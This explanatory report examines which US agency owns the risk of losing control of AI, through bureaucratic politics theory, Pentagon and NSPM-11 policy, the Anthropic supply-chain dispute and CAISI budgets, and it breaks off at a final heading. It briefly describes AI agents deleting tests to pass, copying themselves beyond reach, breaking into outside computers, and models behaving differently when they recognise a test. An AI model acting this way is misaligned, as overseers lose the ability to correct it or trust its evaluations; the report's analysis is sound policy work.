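# Which government agency owns the risk of losing control of AI: missions, budgets and turf

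## Loss-of-control risk and the bureaucratic politics model

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts in ways its developers or operators do not intend and they cannot readily stop or correct it. A government that takes this possibility seriously has to make someone responsible for addressing it. In the United States, several agencies already handle some part of AI. The Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) buys and fields it, the intelligence agencies follow what foreign states do with it, and the Department of Commerce restricts exports of advanced chips and tests new models. Each has its own mission, budget and jurisdiction. Since the 1960s, political scientists have argued that such divisions shape what officials notice and what they press for. If they are right, a danger that falls within no agency's mission may get little attention,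 however serious it is.

### Loss of control, misalignment and misuse

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, to make a piece of software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. This is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues (here, a passing score) and what its developers or users want (working software). The company has not lost control, because an engineer who notices can restore the tests in a minute. The company would have lost control if the agent had also copied itself to an outside server and kept working after the engineer revoked its access.

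Misalignment is only one cause of loss of control. If engineers misconfigure a test environment, a system can reach computers they never meant it to touch, even if it pursues exactly the goal they set.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for their own ends. When a criminal gets a model to write malware, the model is doing what he asked. An ordinary malfunction, such as a false answer or a faulty line of code, doesn't involve anyone misusing the system, but the user can discard the output and try again. The categories can overlap, since someone might deliberately release an agent that nobody, including him, can then stop.

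These distinctions matter to a government because they affect which officials take charge. Police officers, spies and soldiers know how to pursue a culprit who misuses AI, and a regulator can fine the seller of a defective product. But when a system's makers cannot stop it, there may be no hostile person behind it, and the makers may be as surprised as anyone.

The broadest current assessment of the danger is the International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published on 3 February 2026. Over 100 experts contributed, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Computer Weekly grouped loss of control with malfunctions, separate from malicious use. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, systems have become better at working autonomously, which makes it harder for people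 to step in and limit damage, and the risk of losing control remains. Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe cases are. The report predates the incidents that came to light in July 2026, in which AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' computers.

Some of the disagreement is about what "loss of control" means. Strict definitions cover only cases with no clear way to regain control, while looser ones include episodes that operators end within hours. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to assess and mitigate loss-of-control threats, yet policymakers still lack an agreed definition they can act on. They may therefore raise false alarms over minor events or miss the early signs of a serious one. Researchers do treat loss-of-control risk assessment as a field of its own, and it has a separate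 heading in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Three explanations of one decision

The theory that links an agency's position to its view of a danger grew out of the Cuban missile crisis. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and eight days later President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison gave three explanations for the choice of a blockade, each based on a different idea of what a government is. He published a journal version in 1969 and expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

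His rational policy model treats the state as a single actor with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of where each option leads. The state picks the option whose consequences it values most. To explain an act, the analyst works backwards and looks for the goal to which that act was the best means. Kennedy's advisers, who met as an Executive Committee, weighed six courses:

- Doing nothing would have let the Soviet Union double its missile capability and would have emptied a public presidential warning of meaning.
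- Diplomatic pressure would have given the Soviets time to finish the sites, or invited them to demand concessions.
- A secret approach to Fidel Castro would have missed the people in charge, since Soviet troops guarded and controlled the missiles.
- An invasion would have set American soldiers against some 20,000 Soviet ones.
- An air strike would have killed Russians without warning and might have left some missiles intact.
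- A blockade lay between inaction and attack, left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and put any clash in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was strongest.

On this account the blockade won on its merits.

In the organisational process model, by contrast, leaders oversee a loose collection of organisations, each of which handles its part of a problem by routine. Leaders depend on these organisations for information and for the options they choose among. The best predictor of what an organisation will do next is, roughly, what it is already doing.

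On this view, the question is why the committee dropped the air strike, which most of its members, including Kennedy, had preferred at first. The committee left the details to the Air Force. Its planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed strikes on every missile site, storage depot and airport, and on the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. A general told Kennedy he could promise no more than 90 per cent effectiveness. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed only extensive bombing would hit them. In the second week of the crisis, a closer look showed that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days. The planners then drew up the limited strike the committee had wanted all along, but the blockade was already in place.

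Routine and disputes over turf, the tasks and jurisdiction that an agency defends as its own, had already delayed the discovery of the missiles. On 4 October an interagency committee decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the successful flight came ten days later. Pentagon officials argued that an officer in uniform should fly the plane because there was a real chance it would be shot down. Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officials replied that this was an intelligence operation and therefore theirs. The State Department pressed for something less risky, such as a drone. In the end Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's aircraft. The dispute used up days that mattered, since Kennedy later said that he would probably have chosen less prudently with less time.

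The vocabulary of this subject comes from the third model, bureaucratic politics. In this model, government decisions result from bargaining among officials whose positions reflect the agencies they lead. The bargaining can produce an outcome that none of them intended.

In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw a chance to use their existing plans to remove Castro. The CIA's director, John McCone, who had predicted the Soviet missiles in Cuba, wanted to bomb them. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, at first argued that the missiles changed little in the military balance, but settled for a blockade once he saw that President Kennedy would insist on a strong response. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, likened a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, also favored the blockade.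 The president trusted these three advisers most, and the Air Force's mistaken estimate strengthened their case. He tentatively chose the blockade two days after he first heard of the missiles.

Allison offered the three accounts as a way of generating hypotheses and did not claim to have tested them. The case also shows the limits of position as a predictor. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs worked in the same department and wanted opposite things, and an observer could not have predicted Robert Kennedy's view from his post as attorney general. Allison allowed for this, since officials bring their own temperaments, commitments and debts to a post. He thought position predicted most reliably in disputes over budgets and procurement, as when an admiral called the Air Force's B-36 bomber a bad gamble with national security and the Secretary of the Air Force praised its reach. Critics have gone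 much further. Bernstein, for example, concluded in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the revised edition of 1999 left some of the theory's conceptual problems unresolved.

### Where officials sit and what agencies protect

The saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", known as Miles's law, sums up the bureaucratic politics model. The blog post *Miles' Law* (2018) reproduces the account of its origin that Rufus Miles, a senior civil servant, gave in 1978. In the late 1940s he ran a branch of the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed federal agencies' spending requests. One of his examiners harshly criticized an agency whose budget he reviewed, and that agency offered him a better-paid job. The examiner preferred to stay and asked for a raise, but Miles refused. When the examiner left, Miles predicted to a colleague that within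 three or four months the man would be defending the agency and attacking the Bureau. The colleague thought the examiner was too fair-minded for that. Miles recalled that the change took about two months longer than he had predicted.

This is one anecdote, told some thirty years later by the man whose prediction came true. It still illustrates the law more clearly than the missile crisis does, because only the person's post changed. Miles did not think the examiner had behaved badly. Arguing for the agency was now the examiner's job, and Miles would have been disappointed if he had not done it. The law applies even to conscientious officials who do what their posts require.

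The requirements of a post depend on the agency. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, Halperin used the term "organizational essence" for the dominant group's view of what an agency's missions and capabilities should be. Officials defend work close to the essence and neglect other work. Allison's article gives a Soviet example, though he did not use Halperin's term. Until 1960 the Soviet Ground Forces controlled the country's missiles. Their officers saw their mission as war in Europe and had no interest in the missiles' most important use, striking another continent. Allison thought this helped to explain why the Soviet Union was slow to build intercontinental missiles. American intelligence analysts, who expected a rational state to build them quickly, forecast a "missile gap" that never appeared.

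Allison observed that organisations usually measure their health by the people assigned to them and the money appropriated. James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989), a general study of how government agencies behave, adds autonomy, meaning an agency's freedom to do its work without rivals or interference. A review from FEE, a free-market foundation, describes an Army procurement official whose job looks like getting the best weapons for the troops, but who must also by law support small businesses, buy American goods and protect the environment. Congress, the president and the courts may each want something different, so the head of an agency spends much effort protecting its funding, power and independence.

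Allison and Wilson disagree about whether agencies want to grow. Allison wrote, after the quarrel over the U-2, that vigorous organisations are imperialistic. Wilson held that they are not so by nature, at least according to a reader's review on Goodreads, and that even officials with a reputation for empire-building try to shed some missions. The two views can be reconciled. The CIA and the Air Force fought over a flight that both regarded as their kind of work, but an agency's head has reason to refuse a task that is far from the agency's essence and brings new overseers and a good chance of blame, even if it comes with money. For a danger as unfamiliar as loss of control, the theory therefore allows two opposite failures, in which several agencies fight over the task or all of them refuse it.

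### What it means to own a risk

To own a risk, an agency has to pass five tests. It can mention a danger in its strategy papers, or employ a few people who worry about it, without being responsible for it in any useful sense.

| Test | What to ask | How an agency can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Does a law or a presidential order assign it this risk? | Its instructions cover "AI" or "security" in general |
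| Money | Does it have funds for this work? | The work depends on what other programmes leave over |
| Staff | Do people with the right skills work on it full time? | It borrows experts, who then go home |
| Authority to act | Can it demand information, or order a halt? | It can only ask, and a company can decline |
| Answerability | Which official has to explain a failure? | Several took part and none was in charge |

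An agency can pass some of these tests and fail others. A government laboratory that examines models by agreement with their developers might have a mandate, a budget and excellent staff, but no power to stop a release. An agency is especially likely to have authority without answerability, or the reverse. *Miles' Law* lists six maxims that Miles attached to his law. The first is that every manager's responsibility exceeds his authority, and that a manager who tries to close the gap will probably lose some of both. An official who knows this has a reason to avoid being answerable for AI systems that private companies build and run.

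The thesis examined here applies this theory to AI. According to this thesis, the positions officials occupy lead defence, intelligence and commerce agencies to treat AI as a race to build or buy the most capable systems and keep them from rivals. Also under the thesis, agencies and their officials get no reward for working on misalignment, whether in larger budgets, career advancement or more secure jurisdiction.

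This claim has not been established. The model's best-known evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days and involved a human adversary, whereas AI policy has run for years. The second half of the claim would fail if some agency's appropriations or standing had risen because of its work on misalignment. The first half would weaken if officials who moved between agencies kept the same view of AI, unlike Miles's examiner. Officials' positions may also have little to do with it. They may judge the danger to be small or remote, and legislators and voters, who sit in no agency, may give it just as little thought.

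## How agency missions turn AI into a capability contest

An agency can overlook a danger without anyone in it choosing to. Its staff learn from the mission what counts as success. They build measures of it because Congress and their superiors ask for evidence, and over the years they gather data on those measures and learn to predict them well. They then use these measures to compare options. A planner who wants to consider some other effect has no data on it and no accepted method for calculating it, so the effect drops out of the decision even if everyone at the agency knows it exists.

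Lynn Eden, in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), traced this sequence through half a century of American planning for nuclear war.

### Why nuclear planners left out fire

A nuclear weapon destroys by blast and by fire. Air Force planners calculated blast damage carefully but left out fire for decades. Eden described a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. The blast would crush the building and knock down others nearby. Within tens of minutes, a single fire would cover a much larger area, some 40 to 65 square miles. By an estimate she called very conservative, firestorms double the damage that modern nuclear weapons cause.

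Eden attributed the omission to the planners' organisational frame, an agency's settled way of defining problems. *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006) quotes the book's definition, in which the frame determines what counts as a problem, how people represent it and what they require of a solution. The Air Force's frame grew out of its doctrine of precision bombing, in which a raid succeeds if it knocks out a particular factory or base. By the early 1950s its intelligence analysts had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that helped them predict blast damage with considerable accuracy. They knew that nuclear explosions could cause mass fires, but they thought that fires involved too many unknowns to predict.

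This way of thinking then affected the evidence. On 17 March 1953, testers in Nevada destroyed a house with a bomb, and photographs of its collapse became famous. They had made the house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast better. The test therefore produced no data on fire, and the lack of data remained a reason to leave fire out.

*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) collects declassified documents in which officials repeatedly raised the problem of fire damage. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research arm, expected a five-megaton bomb on a city to cause a firestorm reaching four miles from the centre. In 1957 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission reported that the Pentagon had suppressed a study of overlooked "bonus" effects and destroyed every copy. In November 1960, as a new joint staff was completing the first unified plan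 for nuclear war, President Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the planners had used blast as their only measure of damage. The Secretary of Defense and the head of the Navy made the same objection, and the head of the Navy also regarded the joint staff as an Air Force grab for power. The staff answered in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur".

In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode, under contract to the Defense Nuclear Agency, developed a method for predicting mass fires. He and a colleague argued that these predictions could be as reliable as those for blast. Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled the research in the early 1990s. He said that "fire is gravy," meaning that it only made things worse for the enemy and didn't need to be measured. Eden concluded that the United States had built far more warheads than its own plans required.

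The physicist Peter Zimmerman replied to Eden that no reliable way to calculate mass fires had existed before the 1980s, and that the blast at Hiroshima destroyed a far larger area than the fire did. In a review of *Whole World on Fire*, Zimmerman (2005) saw ordinary bureaucratic inertia where he believed Eden saw a conspiracy. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, defended the book as carefully researched, though he admitted that he was not disinterested. Zimmerman's point about calculation largely excuses the planners of the 1950s, but it doesn't explain Colley's decision, because planners had a method by then. The inertia he described is also close to what Eden meant by a frame. Hughes wondered whether planners had found fire too horrible to think about. Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, said that she had looked for such feelings and found none that mattered. She also conceded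 that she had treated a contested science as settled and had not compared the Americans with the British or the Soviets. Her study therefore shows that an agency's mission can determine what it measures, but not how often this happens.

Fire and loss of control also differ in a way that favours the military. Fire would have added to the destruction that planners were already trying to cause, so Colley could ignore it without harming the mission as he saw it, whereas any commander would consider losing control of a weapon a failure.

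### Measuring speed at the Pentagon

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins", and he ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force, led by seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models. The projects' leaders must demonstrate progress to the Deputy Secretary every month. Hegseth put the Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of most of the measuring.

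| Measure | What it counts | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment velocity and cycle time | How fast the seven projects field and update systems | Monthly reports to the Deputy Secretary |
| Model delivery | Whether a new model reaches users within 30 days of its public release | Which models the Pentagon buys |
| Usage and mission impact | How much people use a system, and how much it helps | Future funding, and which systems the Pentagon drops |
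| Objectivity | Whether a model answers truthfully, without "ideological 'tuning'" | Which models the Pentagon buys |

None of these measures tracks how often an agent exceeds its instructions or how quickly an operator can stop one. A serious failure might lower a system's score for mission impact if it happened in the field and someone recorded it. It would show up in the speed measures only as a delay, and only if someone halted the work to investigate.

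Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He may have regarded the testing requirements themselves as obstacles, rather than just wanting to speed up testing, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treated barriers in these areas as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). An official whose project is stuck in testing can take the matter to the board, but the strategy creates no comparable channel for an official who thinks a system is not ready.

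One sentence in the memo may bear directly on misalignment. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must accept that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment. If he meant it as AI researchers do, he was telling his department to tolerate some misalignment in order to move faster. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, or between a programme and a policy, so he may have been telling them not to wait until everybody agrees.

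The rest of the memo supports the organisational meaning. Hegseth described his own order as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan", and he wanted existing guidance to align with the new strategy. The disputed sentence also appears in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates, where disagreements between offices are an obvious source of delay. However, the memo is about AI models, and people who advise on those models know the technical meaning well. Agreement between offices seems the likelier reading, but it isn't reassuring, because it would mean the unclassified strategy does not deal with misalignment at all. If Hegseth did mean AI alignment, he considered misalignment and ranked it below delay.

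### The dispute over Anthropic's models

Hegseth's one worry about model behavior was that a model might refuse. In the same memo, he demanded models free of any usage policy that might limit lawful military work, and he gave procurement officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Anthropic would not drop the terms that barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

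*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the later court opinion's account of these events. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in Pentagon systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

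Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. One law is a provision of Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under that provision and found it to be "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the act required malicious intent.

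The California court has permanently blocked the Title 10 designation, but the designation under the 2018 act remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep complying with it. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

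The evidence in the case shows what the Pentagon meant by an unreliable model. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

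The Pentagon recognised a problem of control and acted on it forcefully. It feared that a model would obey its maker instead of the commander, whereas in a loss of control the model would obey neither. When a supplier signs the "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon no longer has to worry about that vendor, but the supplier's model may be just as misaligned as before.

### Intelligence agencies and foreign AI

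On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a directive on AI for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies, applications and policies that threaten American security, the economy or "strategic competitiveness".

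An analyst with that assignment will report on how good a rival's models are, what chips they run on and which army is buying them. The order divides AI by nationality, although loss of control can begin in any country's laboratory. It excludes a model that an American company trains in an American data centre, however the model behaves, but could cover a Chinese system that escaped its developers, as a foreign technology that poses a threat.

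NSPM-11 directs the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, to help willing American companies protect their most advanced models through its AI Security Center. The directive mentions distillation attacks, in which an outsider trains a copy on a model's answers, and suggests vetting staff, sharing intelligence and staging mock attacks. It defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. These are the standard aims of cybersecurity, and they mainly concern keeping intruders away from the model. Mock attacks could also reveal misbehaviour by the model itself, but the directive does not call for testing for it.

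NSPM-11 has more on control than the Pentagon's January strategy. All AI that the national security agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the directive defines each of these words:

- Reliability is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended use.
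- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action.

Controllability in this sense is almost the opposite of loss of control, and steerability is close to what AI researchers call alignment. Trump told agencies to prioritise research on all four. He gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems.

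The directive does not use the words "misalignment" or "loss of control", and it does not assign any agency to find out whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are becoming harder to control. Its fifteen addressees do not include the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, the unit that tests such models. The directive defines "AI incident response" to cover malfunctions, attacks, degraded performance and lost data, but its orders never use the term. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may deal with some of this.

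The accountability section of NSPM-11 forbids the agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the directive professes respect for constitutional rights but does little to protect them. Both the prohibition and the complaint concern misuse of AI by officials.

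### Sales, standards and export controls at Commerce

The Department of Commerce treats AI mainly as a product. Its International Trade Administration helps American firms win business abroad, and in July 2025 Trump ordered the department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. Officials can judge that work by the contracts firms sign.

Standards are another of the department's missions. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, helps write the technical specifications that companies and governments agree to follow. In 2025 the department described CAISI's international role as guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and securing American dominance of AI standards. On those terms, CAISI succeeds when American drafts are adopted over foreign ones, although a standard for halting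 a runaway agent would be valuable whoever drafted it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, also part of Commerce, decides which sensitive technologies may leave the country and who may receive them. It succeeds when it keeps them from rivals. *'It feels like early COVID'*, Gold's report for CNN, describes how the department used this power against an American company in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had said that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Commerce then imposed an export-control ban that forced the company to withdraw both Mythos and its public version, Fable. Officials were concerned that people could get around the models' guardrails. Anthropic called the action overblown and said it had no basis in technical fact. The two sides eventually resolved the matter, and Anthropic released the models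 widely.

This fits the organisational process model that Allison developed from the missile crisis. Congress had passed no general law on overseeing AI, so no agency had a power designed for the purpose, and Commerce used the export controls it already had. A model on the internet has users everywhere, which is probably why a ban on exporting it amounted to a ban on offering it at all.

The episode is partial evidence against the idea that agencies see AI only as a race. A department that exists to promote American business took two of the country's most advanced models off the market. But it was responding to the danger of misuse by people who got past the guardrails. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they do little about a model that misbehaves on its developer's own computers, where the July break-in by OpenAI's agents began.

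Commerce and the Pentagon also disagreed over Anthropic. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Miles's law would predict a split like this, with the buyer of weapons insisting on obedience and the promoter of industry taking a softer line. But by then Trump had told Axios that he no longer saw the company as a threat, so Lutnick may have been following the president.

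### How far the rules on obedient weapons reach

Armies have always needed weapons that do what commanders tell them, and former officials have defended NSPM-11 on this ground. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate assessments by two of them. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the directive requires speed and safeguards together. He took it to mean that officials must test a system before they deploy it, monitor it while it runs and be able to cut it off "the moment it goes wrong". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity with the Biden memorandum than change. He approved of the emphasis on human responsibility but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry it out.

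Directive 3000.09 has set the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. Its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (*Speed Over Caution*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). Under the 2023 edition, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request operator input. Developers must test such weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review certain types before development and again before fielding. NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, so some of these details may change. In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted a principle that its AI should be "governable", meaning people can switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

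Other parts of the Pentagon work on reliability. Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983, and the law requires major weapons programmes to undergo such tests before full production. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that law. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research, has paid for work on machines that keep learning while in use, defences against inputs designed to fool an AI system, and mathematical guarantees of what a model can do.

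These serious efforts suggest that the Pentagon cares about control, but they are less suited to controlling a misaligned general-purpose model. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and its 2023 edition excludes autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so it would not cover an office assistant on GenAI.mil or an agent that broke into other computers. The law on operational testing applies to major programmes such as aircraft and missiles. A commercial model that is bought by subscription, and that the Pentagon hopes to replace within 30 days of each new release, will rarely count as one.

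Testing is harder for such a model. Engineers can specify what a missile should do and check that it does, but nobody can write a complete specification for a system that people may ask to do almost anything. Testers also assume that a system will behave in the field as it did in the trial. But researchers have found AI models that act differently when they recognise a test, and a misaligned model with that ability could pass every trial and still fail in use.

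NSPM-11 may even remove one way to stop a faulty system. The president ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a model the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen summarized the rule as no "kill switches". A commander in combat has good reason to want such a rule. But the developer may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw in a model, and it would then have to persuade an official before it could act.

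These rules all concern AI that the government buys or builds, but companies create frontier models and run them for months in their own laboratories first. The order to prioritise research on steerability and controllability could produce methods that also work on those models. However, Trump limited the order to work "in fulfillment of mission requirements" and left the funding to Congress.

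## Why budgets reward capability and not work on misalignment

Before Congress can fund the kind of research NSPM-11 calls for, someone has to request the money, and officials at several levels can shrink or drop the request on the way.

### From request to appropriation

In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) describe how their own agency's budget is set. NIST sends its request to the Department of Commerce, which adjusts it to match the secretary's priorities. Commerce then sends it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which adjusts it to match the president's priorities. The president submits a budget to Congress, where a subcommittee in each chamber drafts a bill covering Commerce, Justice and the science agencies, and the two chambers have to agree on a final version.

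The break-in by OpenAI's agents happened in July 2026, after the president had sent Congress the fiscal 2027 budget. Agencies responding through the ordinary budget process could request money for no earlier than fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027.

At each stage officials look mainly at changes from the year before. Aaron Wildavsky, who interviewed budget officials for *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), found that almost nobody reviewed an agency's budget as a whole. Officials treated last year's amount as a base that would continue and argued about a small increment. In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky expressed this pattern as two equations. An agency requests last year's appropriation times a constant, x(t) = β·y(t−1), and Congress appropriates the request times another constant, y(t) = α·x(t), with a random term added to each. These equations closely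 fitted the histories of most of the 56 non-defence agencies they studied. Under them, an appropriation grows by a factor of about αβ a year. If αβ is 1.05, a $10 million programme reaches only about $16 million after ten years.

Recent budgets mostly fit the pattern. Trump proposed to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 57 per cent in fiscal 2026, but Congress gave it $8.8 billion, a little less than the previous year's $9.1 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. CAISI received $10 million, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies* lists a Biden administration request of $82.7 million for fiscal 2025, when the unit was still called the AI Safety Institute. Congress funded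 that year largely by extending the old budget, so the institute stayed small. The same habit of keeping close to the previous year's funding later protected the NSF from Trump's proposed cut.

Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, who later studied federal spending, found long periods of small changes broken by occasional jumps when political attention moved. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, got a 25 per cent rise in fiscal 2026, to $235 million, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Senate's bill for 2027 would give it $414.2 million to protect advanced technologies "from foreign adversaries", in the words of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Congress can therefore depart quickly from the previous year's budget when it sees AI as a contest with a rival.

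### What a misalignment programme lacks

A line item helps a programme at every stage, because an official who wants to cut the programme has to do it openly. CAISI has weaker protection in the fiscal 2026 budget. In the statement explaining the spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, the NIST unit that tests frontier models. CAISI therefore has a cap but no guaranteed minimum, and it has no separate allotment for misalignment.

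OMB and the appropriators want to know what they will get for the money. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requested $16 million and 34 posts for CAISI, to add to its base of $11 million. It was the only programme increase in a budget that would cut NIST from $1.85 billion to $854 million, so OMB clearly favoured it. NIST justified the increase as a way to promote American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Two of the posts are for senior specialists in cyber offence. The justification promises tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysis of Chinese models, but does not mention loss of control.

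NIST measures the success of the new money by the number of testing reports CAISI publishes. CAISI would publish eight in 2027 with the increase and four without it. Reports at least give Congress something concrete to look at, but counting them doesn't show whether the testing caught dangerous models or missed them. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Its output by NIST's measure is therefore now zero, no matter how much testing its staff still do.

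Another NIST programme shows how support on the appropriations committee can protect funding. The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership supports centres in every state that advise small manufacturers. Trump's 2027 budget would have eliminated its $175 million. The House draft restored all of it, and added $274.6 million for projects that individual members had requested, according to Gates and Szakal. The same draft gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president had asked for. Every member of the subcommittee has manufacturers at home who would notice if their centre closed. Research on misalignment has no such constituency, and is done in only a handful of university towns and company offices.

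CAISI has supporters in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has a bill to authorise $20 million a year for it, told a hearing in July that it would eventually need closer to $100 million. But he was speaking as a member of the science committee, which can authorise a programme and suggest an amount but has to leave the funding itself to the appropriations committees.

Contractors do much of the persuading for military programmes, because they build the product, employ voters and can afford lobbyists. CAISI's nearest equivalent to these contractors is the AI industry, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the unit's funding. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised a letter to House appropriators from 26 companies, universities and advocacy groups. Some of the signatories, such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, exist because of worries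 about advanced AI, but the letter's first argument was the need to maintain "the United States' edge". It mentioned protecting the public from harm, but not AI that escapes control. The signatories probably judged their readers well, since the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents NIST's AI research as a way "to enhance American competitiveness".

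### Do officials gain from larger budgets?

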